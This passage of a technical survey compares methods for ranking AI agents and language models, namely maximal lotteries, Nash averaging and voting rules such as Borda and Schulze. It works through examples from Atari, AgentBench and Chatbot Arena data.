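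No deterministic rule can have both population consistency and Condorcet consistency. Borda's rule, which scores an alternative by how often voters prefer it to the others, has only population consistency. Bradley–Terry leaderboards are nearly equivalent to Borda's rule, since Halpern and colleagues show that an unrestricted Bradley–Terry fit ranks alternatives exactly by their Borda scores. Brandl and Brandt prove that a deterministic rule with population consistency also cannot have clone invariance. Among the nine rules that Lanctot and colleagues compare, only maximal lotteries have all three properties.

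Population consistency is a limited guarantee in practice, because two sets of results rarely give exactly the same lottery unless they share a Condorcet winner. The proof also assumes that merging gives the two sets the same relative weight in every pairing, which leaderboards do not ensure. Suppose one batch of votes has the running example's margins, 0.2, 0.4 and 0.8, and another has half of each. Both give the same lottery. But if nearly all the votes on A against B come from the first batch and nearly all the others from the second, the pooled margins are close to 0.2, 0.2 and 0.4, and the weights move to 0.25, 0.5 and 0.25. Lanctot and colleagues avoid this problem by using differences in votes instead of shares, since these differences add up when batches are pooled.

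Signs violate population consistency. In both the running example and an equally large batch where B beats A 70% of the time, C beats B 60% and A beats C 60%, signs give every agent a weight of one third. When the two batches are merged, B beats both A and C 55% of the time and gets all the weight. Log-odds also violate population consistency. If the win rates around the cycle are 2/3, 2/3 and 4/5 in one batch and 4/5, 4/5 and 16/17 in another, both batches give B a weight of 0.5, but merging them in equal parts gives B 0.485.

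### What the uniqueness theorems prove

Brandl and colleagues prove that maximal lotteries are the only rule with both population consistency and composition consistency. The theorem assumes that voters rank all the alternatives without ties and that only the share of voters with each ranking matters. It covers rules that vary continuously with these shares, follow a unanimous preference between two alternatives and return a single lottery for almost every electorate. If a rule allows two lotteries, it must also allow any mixture of them. The theorem also requires an infinite supply of possible alternatives.

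The harder half of the proof supposes that a rule meets all the conditions but sometimes returns a lottery that is not maximal. Brandl and colleagues show that such a rule would return an even lottery over the same two or more alternatives throughout a region of electorates. In part of that region there is a Condorcet winner, and the rule would also have to return the lottery that picks this winner with certainty. The rule would therefore return more than one lottery throughout that part, which contradicts the condition that it almost always returns only one.

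Other rules satisfy some of the conditions. Random dictatorship, which picks a voter at random and takes that voter's favourite, has population consistency but not composition consistency. Replacing each margin by its cube preserves composition consistency but violates population consistency when there are four or more alternatives. A second theorem replaces composition consistency with clone invariance and Condorcet consistency.

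Brandl and Brandt (2026) extend the result to electorates with a finite number of voters, but it still requires an infinite supply of alternatives. They show that for any fixed universe of five or more alternatives, another rule satisfies both consistency conditions and sometimes returns extra lotteries that are not maximal. The theorem therefore supports maximal lotteries as a general method for pools of any size, but does not single them out for one fixed pool.

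The theorem also assumes complete rankings, but a table of match results may not come from rankings. A voter who ranks A, B and C can agree with at most two of the statements "A over B", "B over C" and "C over A", so the three shares can add up to at most 200%. In the running example they add up to 220%, so no set of rankings could produce that table. Maximal lotteries keep both consistency properties on such tables, but the uniqueness proof does not cover these cases.

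A separate theorem starts from Kenneth Arrow's impossibility result of 1951. Arrow considered methods that turn individual rankings into a collective one. He required them to respect unanimous preferences and to compare two options only by how individuals compare those two, and showed that with three or more options only a dictatorship does both. Brandl and Brandt (2017), in *Arrovian Aggregation of Convex Preferences*, keep both requirements but let people choose among mixtures of the options, and they do not require preferences over mixtures to be transitive. In place of transitivity they assume:

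- continuity: a small change to a mixture does not reverse a strict preference
- convexity: if two mixtures are both better than a third, so is any blend of the two
- symmetry: one mixture is better than another to the same degree as the second is worse than the first

If the range of possible preferences is rich enough, only one such method also treats all individuals equally, and the mixture it ranks highest is a maximal lottery.

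Under the same assumptions, each person prefers whichever mixture is more likely to give the better option. Someone who ranks proposal A above B and B above C must then prefer a mixture of two thirds A and one third C to getting B for certain, however bad C is. This is a lot to assume about people, but it fits pairwise votes well, because a vote records which answer won and not by how much. It fits badly when some losses are much worse than others, as when a medical model is slightly better in most cases and dangerous in the rest.

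### The support as a shortlist

Evaluators who do not need the probabilities can report only the support, which is the set of agents with positive weight. Laffond, Laslier and Le Breton studied this set for games whose payoffs are the signs of the margins, and called it the bipartisan set. The same game also models competition between two political parties. Khalaf and colleagues also use the name when the payoffs are the margins themselves, and regard the set as a natural "top tier" of models.

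A shortlist is easiest to read when the maximal lottery is unique. *On the Structure of Stable Tournament Solutions* (2020) credits two independent proofs that it is always unique when only the signs of the margins are used and no pair ties. When the margins themselves are used, it is unique if an odd number of voters rank everything without ties. *A Natural Adaptive Process for Collective Decision-Making* (2021) describes the margin tables with several maximal lotteries as negligible. Such tables are more common in evaluation data than this suggests, because exact copies tie with each other and so do agents with few games. Khalaf and colleagues shortlist every agent that has positive weight in at least one maximal lottery.

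Gordienko and colleagues suggest a shortlist made up of the smallest group whose members all beat everyone outside it. The bipartisan set can be smaller. Suppose D beats A but loses to B and C. D belongs to the group because it beats A, but it gets no weight in the lottery. Counting a win as 1 and a loss as −1, the lottery of one third each on A, B and C beats D by an expected margin of one third. If every match result is a coin toss, the smallest such group usually contains all the agents, while the bipartisan set contains about half of them, according to *Reinforcement learning from comparisons* (2013). More realistic preferences give shorter lists. Brandl and colleagues cite simulations in which the support averaged fewer than four alternatives in pools of up to 30.

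A maximal lottery over a large pool can still include many agents. *Approximately Dominating Sets in Elections* (2025) shows that in an election a small group of candidates can approximate a maximal lottery. The size of the group depends on how much error the evaluator accepts, not on the number of candidates. Under the older guarantee for zero-sum games in general, the group size grows with the logarithm of the number of choices.

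Other definitions of a top tier can select entirely different agents. An agent is in the Banks set, for instance, if it leads a group of agents that form a consistent order and no outsider beats every member of the group. *The Banks Set and the Bipartisan Set May Be Disjoint* (2023) constructs a table of 36 agents in which 9 belong to the bipartisan set and the other 27 to the Banks set. Such a table is unlikely to occur in practice, but it shows that "top tier" has no single meaning once there are cycles.

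Reporting only the support also gives up population consistency. In the nine-task example, X is on the shortlist for each set of tasks, but the shortlist for all nine contains only Z.

### Choosing by lot

The oldest objection to maximal lotteries is that they leave decisions to chance. *Nash without Numbers* (2026) notes that people sometimes avoid probabilistic voting rules because they dislike random election outcomes. Brandl and colleagues quote Felsenthal and Machover, who thought that "nothing could be fairer than the use of lottery" but doubted whether society would accept it. Brandl and colleagues agree that drawing lots for the US presidency would be highly controversial, but point out that the ancient Athenians chose officials by lot and regarded this as a mark of democracy.

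One reply is that maximal lotteries rarely randomise. They do so only when there is no Condorcet winner, whereas random dictatorship randomises in almost every election. Brandl and colleagues cite a review of 37 empirical studies which concluded that majority cycles are probably not widespread. This reply is weaker when there are many alternatives. In one simulation with 15 voters, a Condorcet winner existed 98% of the time with three alternatives but only 59% with 50.

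Some people may also dislike the risk of a bad draw, even if they prefer the lottery on average. This matters most for one-time decisions. When a group chooses a place for lunch every day, or a radio station picks the next song, good and bad draws even out. Random choice is also less unusual for language models, which already sample their answers at random, and *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (2025) applies the method to align them with human preferences.

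There is also evidence that chance can improve the choice itself. Suppose voters and candidates are points on a map, and each voter wants a nearby candidate. The distortion of a voting rule is the worst possible ratio between the voters' expected total distance to the rule's choice and their total distance to the best candidate. *Breaking the Metric Voting Distortion Barrier* (2023) reports that maximal lotteries have a distortion of 3, and that no rule based only on pairwise vote shares does better, randomized or not. According to *Stable Voting Rules on the Edge of Optimal Metric Distortion* (2026), every earlier rule with a distortion below 3 mixes exact or approximate maximal lotteries with another rule. Distortion measures how well a rule serves voters, so these results matter more for choosing a model for many users than for measuring skill.

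### What the weights mean when nobody draws

An evaluator who publishes a lottery over agents usually does not intend to draw an agent from it, so most objections to choosing by chance do not apply. But the probabilities must then mean something other than each agent's chance of being drawn.

The probabilities in a maximal lottery can be shares of something divisible, such as time or money. Brandl and Brandt give the example of 100 delegates who must choose among four budget proposals. Proposal A beats B by 40 votes, B beats C by 10, and C beats A by 10. The formula for a three-way cycle gives A and B one sixth each and C two thirds, and the fourth proposal gets nothing. The delegates blend the three budgets in these proportions rather than drawing one at random, so 25% of the money goes to education and 30% to health.

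A company that offers several language models could divide its traffic in the same way. In the running example, it would send about 57% of requests to B, 29% to A and 14% to C. If the margins hold for its users, they would prefer the mixture's answers to any single agent's at least half the time. This assumes the company assigns requests at random. It can do better if it can tell which agent suits which request.

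The lottery can also serve as a standard opponent for measuring agents. Agents outside the support may still do well against it, and a second lottery over just those agents can be used to begin ranking them. Agents inside the support can't be ranked this way, since each has an expected margin of exactly 0 against the lottery. In the running example, A, B and C all score 0, although their weights range from 0.143 to 0.571.

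## Nash averaging: scoring agents and tasks against the equilibrium

Balduzzi and colleagues wanted a rating that ignores redundant data, is robust to small changes in the data and agrees with intuition in simple cases. Their method, Nash averaging, finds the game's equilibrium and then scores every agent by how well it does against that equilibrium.

### The procedure

For agents that play each other directly, there are three steps:

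1. Enter the log-odds of every pairing in a matrix M, so that M(i, j) is positive if agent i usually beats agent j.
2. Find the equilibrium mixture p* of the game in which each player names an agent. If there are several, take the one with the highest entropy.
3. Score each agent i by its expected payoff against p*, which is the sum of M(i, j) × p*(j) over all j. In matrix form, the scores are Mp*.

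Entropy measures how evenly a mixture spreads its weight across agents. It equals −Σ p(i) ln p(i), where p(i) is the weight on agent i. It is 0 when one agent has all the weight and highest when all agents have equal weight.

The second step matters because a game can have many equilibria. Suppose X and Y tie, and both beat Z, X by 1 and Y by 2. Any mixture of X and Y is then an equilibrium, and Z's score could be anything from −1 to −2. The equilibrium mixtures of a zero-sum game form a convex set, so any blend of two equilibria is also an equilibrium. Entropy is strictly concave, so exactly one mixture in the set maximises it. In this example, that mixture is half X and half Y, which gives Z a score of −1.5.

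Maximizing entropy also determines how copies share their weight. In the cycle of A, B and C, C has a weight of 0.118 when the payoffs are log-odds. If the pool contains an exact copy of C, any split of that weight between the two is an equilibrium, but an even split has the highest entropy, so each gets 0.059.

### A fourth agent

Suppose a fourth agent, D, joins A, B and C. It loses to A in 80% of games, to B in 70% and to C in 60%.

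| | against A | against B | against C | against D | weight in p* | Nash average | average log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 0.41 | −2.20 | 1.39 | 0.246 | 0 | −0.10 |
| B | −0.41 | 0 | 0.85 | 0.85 | 0.637 | 0 | 0.32 |
| C | 2.20 | −0.85 | 0 | 0.41 | 0.118 | 0 | 0.44 |
| D | −1.39 | −0.85 | −0.41 | 0 | 0 | −0.93 | −0.66 |

The old mixture of A, B and C is still an equilibrium, because D loses to all three. D gets no weight, since any mixture that included it would lose to the old one. Its Nash average is

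0.246 × (−1.39) + 0.637 × (−0.85) + 0.118 × (−0.41) = −0.93.

Log-odds of −0.93 correspond to a deficit of about 161 Elo points. D wins about 29% of its games against opponents drawn from the mixture.

A, B and C tie at 0. No agent can score above 0 against p*, because p* is an equilibrium. The average of the agents' scores, weighted by p*, is the expected payoff when both players use p*, which is 0. If A scored below 0, B or C would therefore have to score above 0, which is impossible. Game theorists call this the indifference principle: every choice with positive weight in an equilibrium earns the same payoff against it, because a player would otherwise shift weight from the worse choices to the better ones.

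The last column of the table is the plain average that Balduzzi and colleagues wanted to replace. It ranks C first and D last, but adding two more copies of C moves D (−0.58) above A (−0.80), because A loses so heavily to C. A still beats D in 80% of games. The Nash averages stay at 0 for A and −0.93 for D.

### How it differs from a maximal lottery

When agents are evaluated against each other, Nash averaging and maximal lotteries solve the same kind of game. If the matrix holds margins instead of log-odds, p* is the maximal lottery with the highest entropy, and D's Nash average in the example above is a margin of −0.43.

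*Deviation Ratings* distinguishes an agent's mass rating, its probability in the equilibrium, from its payoff rating, its expected payoff against the equilibrium. Rating agents by a maximal lottery gives a mass rating, and Nash averaging gives a payoff rating. The mass rating ranks B first, then A, then C, while the payoff rating gives all three the same score. But if several weak agents join the pool, they all get a mass rating of 0, and only the payoff rating separates them.

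The two kinds of rating also treat copies differently. C and its copy each have half of C's old weight, but both still have a Nash average of 0. *Re-evaluating Open-ended Evaluation of Large Language Models* (Liu, Gemp and colleagues, 2025) reports the same pattern among prompts in a three-player game, where redundant prompts kept high ratings but had much less weight than other prompts with similar ratings. An item's payoff describes how good it is by itself, whereas its weight also depends on how many others are like it.

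A payoff rating also respects dominance. If one agent does at least as well as another against every opponent, its Nash average can't be lower than the other's, because both agents face the same mixture.

Nash averaging also accepts more kinds of payoffs than a maximal lottery, which needs a comparison between every pair of agents. It works with any two-player zero-sum game, even if the players choose from different lists, such as agents and tasks, so it can use a table of task scores directly.

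### Agents against tasks

When agents are scored on tasks, the agent player maximizes the score and the task player minimizes it. An agent's Nash average is its expected score on the equilibrium mixture of tasks. A task's Nash average is its difficulty, defined as the negative of the expected score that the equilibrium mixture of agents gets on that task.

Balduzzi and colleagues set this up as a symmetric game in which each player picks an agent and a task. A player's payoff is its agent's score on the opponent's task minus the score of the opponent's agent on the player's task. Lanctot and colleagues prove that this game splits into two copies of the simpler game, so an evaluator needs to solve only one of them.

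The earlier table of three agents and three tasks shows what the method does:

| | Task 1 | Task 2 | Task 3 | Average | Nash average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent 1 | 89 | 93 | 76 | 86 | 85.06 |
| Agent 2 | 85 | 85 | 85 | 85 | 85.00 |
| Agent 3 | 79 | 74 | 99 | 84 | 85.06 |
| Weight in the equilibrium | 0.70 | 0 | 0.30 | | |

The agent player uses Agent 1 with probability 0.61 and Agent 3 with probability 0.39. This mixture scores 85.06 on Tasks 1 and 3, and 85.52 on Task 2. The task player therefore gives Task 2 zero probability, although it has the lowest average score of the three. Task 2 is hard for Agent 3 but easy for Agent 1, which the mixture uses more often.

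Balduzzi and colleagues then add a fourth task that is a slight variant of the third, with scores of 77, 84 and 98. The averages change to 83.75, 84.75 and 87.5, which reverses the ranking. The Nash averages do not change, because the equilibrium mixture of agents scores 85.27 on the new task, slightly more than on the third, so the task player gains nothing by putting weight on it.

These Nash averages are also nearly equal. The method protects against the misleading ranking, but it gives little reason to prefer any of the three agents.

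### What the theorem guarantees

Balduzzi and colleagues prove a theorem with three parts, one for each property they wanted.

The first is invariance to copies, and the argument is the same as for maximal lotteries. Only the total weight of an agent and its copy affects anyone's payoff, so splitting the agent's old weight between the two in any proportion gives an equilibrium of the larger game. Conversely, adding the two weights in any equilibrium of the larger game gives an equilibrium of the original game.

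The proof works if the original game has only one equilibrium, because the larger game's equilibria then differ only in how the copies divide their weight, which doesn't affect any score. But it is incomplete if there are several equilibria, because maximizing entropy can select a different one after the copying. In the example with X, Y and Z, adding a copy of X changes the mixture from half X and half Y to one third each on X, its copy and Y. X and its copy together now have two thirds of the weight, so Z's Nash average rises from −1.5 to −1.33.

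This can even change a ranking. Suppose another agent, W, loses to X by 1.9 and to Y by 1. Before the copying, W scores −1.45 and ranks just ahead of Z, which scores −1.5. Afterwards, W scores −1.6 and falls behind Z, which scores −1.33. The agents at the top are not affected, because any agent with positive weight in one equilibrium scores exactly 0 against every equilibrium.

Liu and colleagues trace the weakness to entropy, which counts copies of a choice as separate choices. If a player has two distinct choices and one of them appears b times, the highest-entropy mixture puts b/(1 + b) of the weight on the repeated choice instead of one half. Their own method uses a modified entropy that accounts for copies. They still describe Nash averaging as fully clone invariant for two-player zero-sum games, as does *Deviation Ratings*. This is correct when the equilibrium is unique, but exact ties,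 which are common in small samples, can produce exceptions.

The second part of the theorem is continuity. If every entry of the measured matrix is within ε of its true value, the equilibrium of the measured game is an ε-equilibrium of the true one, meaning that no player can gain more than ε by changing strategy. This holds because no agent beats p* in the measured game, and errors of at most ε add at most ε to anyone's expected payoff. For example, if all the log-odds are accurate to within 0.1, no agent's true log-odds against the computed mixture average more than 0.1.

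Balduzzi and colleagues call this property "quite weak". After a very small change in the data, the old mixture remains hard to beat, but the equilibrium and the scores can jump.

The third part, interpretability, covers two extreme cases. A game is purely cyclic if every row of the matrix adds up to 0, as in rock-paper-scissors. Every agent then has an expected payoff of 0 against the equal mixture, so all agents tie and the mixture is an equilibrium. No other mixture has higher entropy. Conversely, if the rows don't all add up to 0, at least one has a positive total, and that agent beats the equal mixture, which is therefore not an equilibrium.

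In a purely transitive game, every entry is the difference between two ratings. At equilibrium, both players choose the agent with the highest rating, or mix evenly among those tied for it. Each agent's Nash average is therefore its rating minus the highest rating. This gives the same order as Elo, but measures scores from the leader instead of from the average. In the version with tasks, the equilibrium puts its weight on the most skilled agents and the hardest tasks.

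Real data usually lie between these extremes, as does the table with A, B, C and D. The theorem does not describe the ratings there, and Balduzzi and colleagues note that such cases have no closed-form description.

### The Atari study of 2018

Balduzzi and colleagues applied the method to published results for 20 agents on 54 Atari games. The agents included DQN (DeepMind's early deep reinforcement-learning program), many of its successors, human players and a program that acts at random. Some programs appeared twice because the data came from four papers. The researchers rescaled each Atari game's scores to run from 0 to 1, then solved the game between agents and tasks.

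Only five agents received any weight: human play, with 33%, and four programs, with 30%, 21%, 14% and 3%. All five tied for first place with a Nash average of 0.354. One of the four programs also had the highest plain average, 0.755, while human play came eighth on that measure with 0.470.

The task player also used only five games:

| Game | Weight | Average rescaled score of all 20 agents |
|---|---|---|
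| Double Dunk | 0.318 | 0.370 |
| Centipede | 0.287 | 0.146 |
| Private Eye | 0.215 | 0.079 |
| Asterix | 0.133 | 0.166 |
| Montezuma's Revenge | 0.047 | 0.074 |

Double Dunk has the largest weight, although about half of the 54 games have lower average scores. It is hard for the equilibrium mixture of agents, though not for agents in general. Pitfall gets no weight, even though the 20 agents averaged only 0.090 on it, because the equilibrium mixture scored 0.356, slightly above the 0.354 it scored on the five games that have weight.

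Balduzzi and colleagues conclude that programs had not yet surpassed humans at Atari. They argue that programs appeared better because the suite contained too many games that suited them and too few that tested specifically human skills.

Lanctot and colleagues instead attribute such ties to what they call adversarial task selection. The task player looks for a mixture of games on which the leading agents are equally good, so the method itself produces the ties. These ties can hide large differences in average score. Suppose P scores 0.9 on nine tasks and 0.1 on a tenth, while Q scores 0.2 on the nine and 1.0 on the tenth. P averages 0.82 and Q averages 0.28, but the task player puts 44% of its weight on the tenth task, which gives both agents a Nash average of 0.55.

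Whether this tie is reasonable depends on the nine tasks. If they are versions of one test, P and Q have one strength each, and the average counted P's strength nine times. If they test nine different skills, P is the more capable agent and the tie is misleading. We can't tell which is true from the scores of P and Q alone.

The Atari tie therefore shows that, for some weighting of the games, human play was better than any mixture of the programs, since otherwise the equilibrium could have left it out. This does not mean that human players were as good as the best programs overall, but it is information that the plain averages do not give.

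Balduzzi and colleagues used a linear-program solver, which finds an equilibrium but not necessarily the one with the highest entropy. They mention an algorithm that should find the highest-entropy equilibrium. The five top agents would still tie under a different equilibrium, because an agent with weight in one equilibrium earns the top score against every equilibrium. The scores of the other 15 agents could change if the task player had more than one equilibrium mixture.

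*Agent57* (Badia, Piot and colleagues, 2020) presented the first program to exceed the standard human benchmark on all 57 games of the usual Atari suite. The earlier programs MuZero and R2D2 did so on 51 and 52 games but often failed completely on the rest. If Agent57 were added to the 2018 table, and the human scores there were the same ones it exceeded, human play would lose all its weight, because an agent that is worse than another on every game can't be part of an equilibrium.

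Badia and colleagues describe Private Eye, Montezuma's Revenge, Pitfall and Venture as especially hard to explore, because a program may need hundreds of actions to earn its first points. The task player used two of these games among its five in 2018, and almost used Pitfall, so the equilibrium reflected some real weaknesses of the programs of the time. Badia and colleagues also note that the benchmark may underestimate what humans can achieve, so neither result settles how programs compare with the best human players.

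*Human-level Atari 200x faster* (2022) reports that a program called MEME averaged about 862,000 points on Asterix after 200 million frames of play, compared with about 763,000 for the earlier Agent57 after 90 billion. Adding scores this high to the 2018 table would push the rescaled scores of much weaker agents towards 0.

### Limits that Balduzzi and colleagues concede

Balduzzi and colleagues argue that evaluators should include every available agent and task, since easy tasks and weak agents do not bias the result. D illustrates this for agents, as adding it left A, B and C where they were. But errors in the data can still distort the result. Suppose a benchmark reports the share of correct answers, and one task has a faulty answer key, so every agent scores 0 on it. An average over 100 tasks would fall slightly for every agent, and the ranking would stay the same. In Nash averaging,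 the task player would put all its weight on the faulty task, and all the agents would tie at 0. Rescaling would expose this task, since all its scores are equal. But if one agent got a point on it by luck, rescaling would not reveal the fault, because that agent would have a rescaled score of 1 and all the others 0.

The method also distinguishes tasks only by the agents' scores. If every agent in the pool does equally well on a test of arithmetic and a test of translation, the two tests count as copies until someone adds an agent that does better on one than on the other. Balduzzi and colleagues therefore expect the method to work best with a diverse set of agents and tasks.

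Another limit of Nash averaging is that it assumes an adversary chooses the tasks. Liu and colleagues observe that theoretical advantages guided this decision. In two-player zero-sum games, equilibria are easy to compute, and all of them protect a player equally well. These are good reasons to choose such a game, but they do not show that an adversary chooses the tasks users face. Someone who knows which tasks an agent will perform, and how often, would learn more from an average weighted by those frequencies. The worst case is more informative when the future tasks are unknown or when an opponent will choose them.

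Balduzzi and colleagues call Nash "a harsh master" and doubt it is the best way to choose training tasks for an agent that is still learning. A beginner might get only tasks it can't do. They add that boosting, a related technique that trains each new model mainly on the examples earlier ones got wrong, works well.

Nash averaging also takes the choice of task weights away from the evaluator. In the Atari study, the equilibrium gave Double Dunk almost a third of the total weight and gave 49 other games none. Balduzzi and colleagues accept that users may have good reasons to disagree with such weights.

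## Voting-as-evaluation: treating each task as a voter

Nash averaging sets the task weights itself, and it needs scores that mean the same thing on every task. Lanctot and colleagues avoid both by using only the order in which agents finish. Their framework, voting-as-evaluation, has three steps:

1. Each task ranks the agents by its own measure, which gives one ballot per task.
2. The evaluator decides how many times each ballot counts, normally once.
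3. A voting rule combines the ballots into one result.

When agents compete directly, each match counts as a voter. A seven-player game gives a ballot that ranks seven agents, and a vote between two chatbots gives a ballot that ranks two.

### The pentathlon

Lanctot and colleagues illustrate this with three agents who compete in archery, basketball, cycling, synchronized swimming and tennis. Nobody can add baskets to cycling times, but every event produces a finishing order. (This A, B and C are not the agents of the running example.)

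| Finishing order, best first | Number of events |
|---|---|
| C, A, B | 2 |
| A, B, C | 1 |
| A, C, B | 1 |
| B, C, A | 1 |

C finishes ahead of A in three of the five events and ahead of B in three, so C is the Condorcet winner. Plurality, which counts first places, gives A and C two each. Borda gives an agent one point for each agent it beats in each event, and A and C tie again with six points each. A makes up for losing to C by beating B four times, while C beats B only three times. Without B, C would beat A under Borda by three points to two.

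Single transferable vote (STV) eliminates B, which has the fewest first places, and passes its ballot to C, giving C three of the five ballots to A's two. Kemeny–Young compares all six possible orders and picks the one that contradicts the fewest pairwise preferences on the ballots. That order is C, A, B, which contradicts 5 of the 15, while the next best, A, C, B, contradicts 6. A maximal lottery puts all its weight on C.

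### Nine rules compared

The table below follows the comparison by Lanctot and colleagues. Cost is the growth in computing time with the number of agents, m.

| Rule | What decides the ranking | Condorcet consistent | Clone consistent | Population consistent | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approval | ballots with the agent in the top k | no | no | yes | m |
| Borda | agents beaten, summed over ballots | no | no | yes | m |
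| Plurality | first places | no | no | yes | m |
| STV | repeated elimination and transfer | no | no | no | m² |
| Copeland | number of rivals beaten head to head | yes | no | no | m² |
| Ranked pairs | pairwise results, largest margin first, skipping any that would close a cycle | yes | yes | no | m³ |
| Schulze | strongest chain of pairwise wins | yes | yes | no | m³ |
| Kemeny–Young | fewest contradicted pairwise results | yes | no | no | m! |
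| Maximal lotteries | equilibrium of the margin game | yes | yes | yes | polynomial |

The "no" entry for STV's clone consistency is doubtful. The single-winner form of STV is clone consistent, because when one clone drops out, its ballots pass to the other. Lanctot and colleagues use a version that can elect several winners, which may explain the entry.

Clone consistency also assumes that no other agent ranks between two clones on any task. Two versions of a language model will often break this condition because another model scores between them on some task, even if only by a fraction of a point.

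Lanctot and colleagues leave the choice of rule to the evaluator, but favour maximal lotteries for their properties and because they require a manageable amount of computation. Kemeny–Young is the only rule that requires too much computation for pools of ordinary size, since 10 agents can be ordered in about 3.6 million ways and 20 in more than 10¹⁸.

### Turning the lottery into a full ranking

A maximal lottery gives zero weight to every agent outside its support, so by itself it can't rank a large pool. Lanctot and colleagues therefore find a maximal lottery, remove every agent with positive weight, and repeat with the remaining agents until none are left. Agents removed in the same round form a level. An agent's score is its level, counted from 0 at the bottom, plus its weight in the lottery from the round in which it was removed.

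In the running example with D, which loses to A, B and C, the first round removes the three agents in the cycle. D is alone in the second round and gets a weight of 1.

| Agent | Level | Weight | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| B | 1 | 0.57 | 1.57 |
| A | 1 | 0.29 | 1.29 |
| C | 1 | 0.14 | 1.14 |
| D | 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

A whole-number score means that the agent received all the weight in its round, and a fractional score indicates a cycle or a tie. The number of levels also indicates how close the results are to a strict ranking. For example, the 25 language models in AgentBench fall into 17 levels.

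The order within a level is harder to justify. A ranks above C here, although C beats A in 90% of games, because each agent's weight in a three-way cycle depends on the margin between the other two. Ranked pairs, Schulze and Kemeny–Young all discard the narrowest win in the cycle, A's 60% against B, and rank the agents B, C, A.

Small samples can produce a cycle and determine the weights of the agents in it. In 33,000 votes from Chatbot Arena, Lanctot and colleagues found a cycle in which GPT4All beat RWKV by 2 votes, RWKV beat ChatGLM by 20, and ChatGLM beat GPT4All by 2. GPT4All received a weight of 0.83 because the margin between its two rivals was the largest. If two of the voters who chose ChatGLM over GPT4All had chosen GPT4All instead, there would have been no cycle.

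Ties can distort the ranking more seriously. In the same data, Koala-13B tied with WizardLM-13B, which came sixth. Giving WizardLM all the weight would have been a maximal lottery for that round, but so was the mixture of the two that the solver returned, which gave Koala a weight of 0.003. This was enough to put Koala on WizardLM's level and in seventh place, above PaLM 2, Vicuna-13B and Vicuna-7B. The Copeland scores imply that all three beat Koala head to head, and Copeland, ranked pairs and Schulze all place Koala tenth. Choosing the highest-entropy lottery would make the result reproducible but would still lift Koala to seventh.

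Lanctot and colleagues state that the repeated procedure keeps the guarantees of maximal lotteries, but they give no proof. Condorcet consistency carries over because an agent that beats everyone left in the pool is always placed alone at the next level. Population consistency also carries over if two sets of results give the same lottery in every round, because the argument for a single lottery then applies to each round.

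Clone consistency holds for the top level but can fail below it. Suppose E joins A, B, C and D. It loses to A in 80% of games, to B in 70% and to D in 60%, but beats C in 55%. The first round removes A, B and C, the second removes D, and E comes last. Now add C′, which has the same results as C against everyone else and beats C in 55% of games. C′ replaces C in the first lottery, so C stays in the pool for the second round. In that round, C beats D, D beats E and E beats C. The weights are 0.4 for C, 0.4 for E and 0.2 for D, so E overtakes D although neither has changed. An exact copy of C would not cause this if the evaluator used the lottery with the highest entropy, because the first round would remove both C and its copy.

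### Atari and AgentBench

In 2023 Lanctot and colleagues applied all nine rules to published scores of eight programs on 54 Atari games. Rainbow, which combines several improvements to DQN, came first under every rule. A3C, the only program from a different family of methods than the others, had the rank that varied most between rules. It came first on 12 games, which put it second under plurality, but it was fifth under Borda and Copeland.

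No two games ranked the eight programs in the same order. Lanctot and colleagues suggest counting repeated ballots as a quick measure of how diverse a set of tasks is. But eight agents can be ordered in 40,320 ways, so even fairly similar tasks will rarely produce identical ballots. The measure would be more informative with three or four agents.

They then added a program that acts at random and a set of human scores. Rainbow still beat every other agent head to head, but plurality and STV now put the human first. The human had the best score on 19 games, and the number of games where Rainbow had the best score fell from 19 to 11. Approval placed the human third, Borda sixth, and all five Condorcet-consistent rules seventh. So whether these programs had overtaken people at Atari depends on the voting rule, because the human excelled at some games but scored below most of the programs on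 many others.

Nash averaging gave a four-way tie for first place both times:

| | Eight programs | With the random program and the human |
|---|---|---|
| Tied for first | Rainbow, distributional DQN, A3C, dueling network | Rainbow, distributional DQN, A3C, human |
| Their Nash average | 0.389 | 0.425 |
| Games with weight | Assault 0.36, Boxing 0.29, Breakout 0.26, Venture 0.09 | Montezuma's Revenge 0.40, Breakout 0.39, Gopher 0.17, Asterix 0.03 |

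Only Breakout appears in both sets of games.

AgentBench tested 25 language models from 2023 on eight tasks. GPT-4 had the best score on seven and came first under every voting rule. Nash averaging put 86.5% of the weight on web shopping, the one task where another model beat GPT-4, and the rest on household tasks. With these weights, GPT-4 and GPT-3.5-turbo tied for first with a score of 0.889.

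### Three objections to Nash averaging

Lanctot and colleagues use these results to object that Nash averaging needs comparable scores, uses few of the tasks, and is sensitive to which agents are in the table.

The need for comparable scores is a limitation when one task counts points and another measures time. It matters much less when every task reports the share of correct answers, and it doesn't matter when agents play each other, because the entries then come from win rates.

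Few tasks have weight because, barring exact coincidences, the two players in a zero-sum game mix over equally many choices at equilibrium. The number of tasks with weight therefore can't exceed the number of agents. Four agents and four games have weight in each of the Atari results above, two models and two tasks on AgentBench, and five agents and five games in the 2018 Atari study. With eight agents, at most eight tasks in a suite of 1,000 would count towards the ratings.

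The unused tasks matter somewhat, since each had to be no harder for the leading mixture than the tasks with weight. But they don't affect the other agents' scores, and a developer who improves on one of them may see no change in rating. On AgentBench, this hides GPT-4's lead on seven of the eight tasks.

Lanctot and colleagues also tried α-Rank, a rating method based on evolutionary dynamics, on the same rescaled Atari scores. It gave each of the 54 games a weight between 0.005 and 0.057, and its ranking resembled those of the voting rules. The concentration of weight on a few tasks therefore comes from using a Nash equilibrium, not from setting agents against tasks. Another remedy is to give the task player a different aim, which is possible in a three-player game.

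The third objection rests mainly on the Atari results, and part of the change there comes from rescaling. The clearest example is the random agent, which beat another agent in only 4 of 486 comparisons. It therefore could not be in the equilibrium, and adding it would have changed nothing on a fixed scale. But it had the lowest score on at least 50 of the 54 games, and those scores became the new zeros, which raised the rescaled scores of the weaker agents.

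The human affected the result in two ways. It had the best score on 19 games, which raised the maximum on those games and lowered the programs' rescaled scores. It also has weight in the new equilibrium, so its results would have changed the task weights on any scale. An evaluator could separate the two effects by solving the game for the eight programs alone, using the ten-agent table's scale. The difference between that result and the ten-agent result would come from the human's performance, and the rest of the change would come from rescaling. Without this run, it is unclear which effect was larger.

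Voting avoids the problem of scale because a new agent never changes the order of the old ones on a ballot, or their head-to-head margins. But some voting rules are still sensitive to new agents, as plurality was when the human took first places from Rainbow. Maximal lotteries are also sensitive when there is no Condorcet winner.

### The cost of using only ballots

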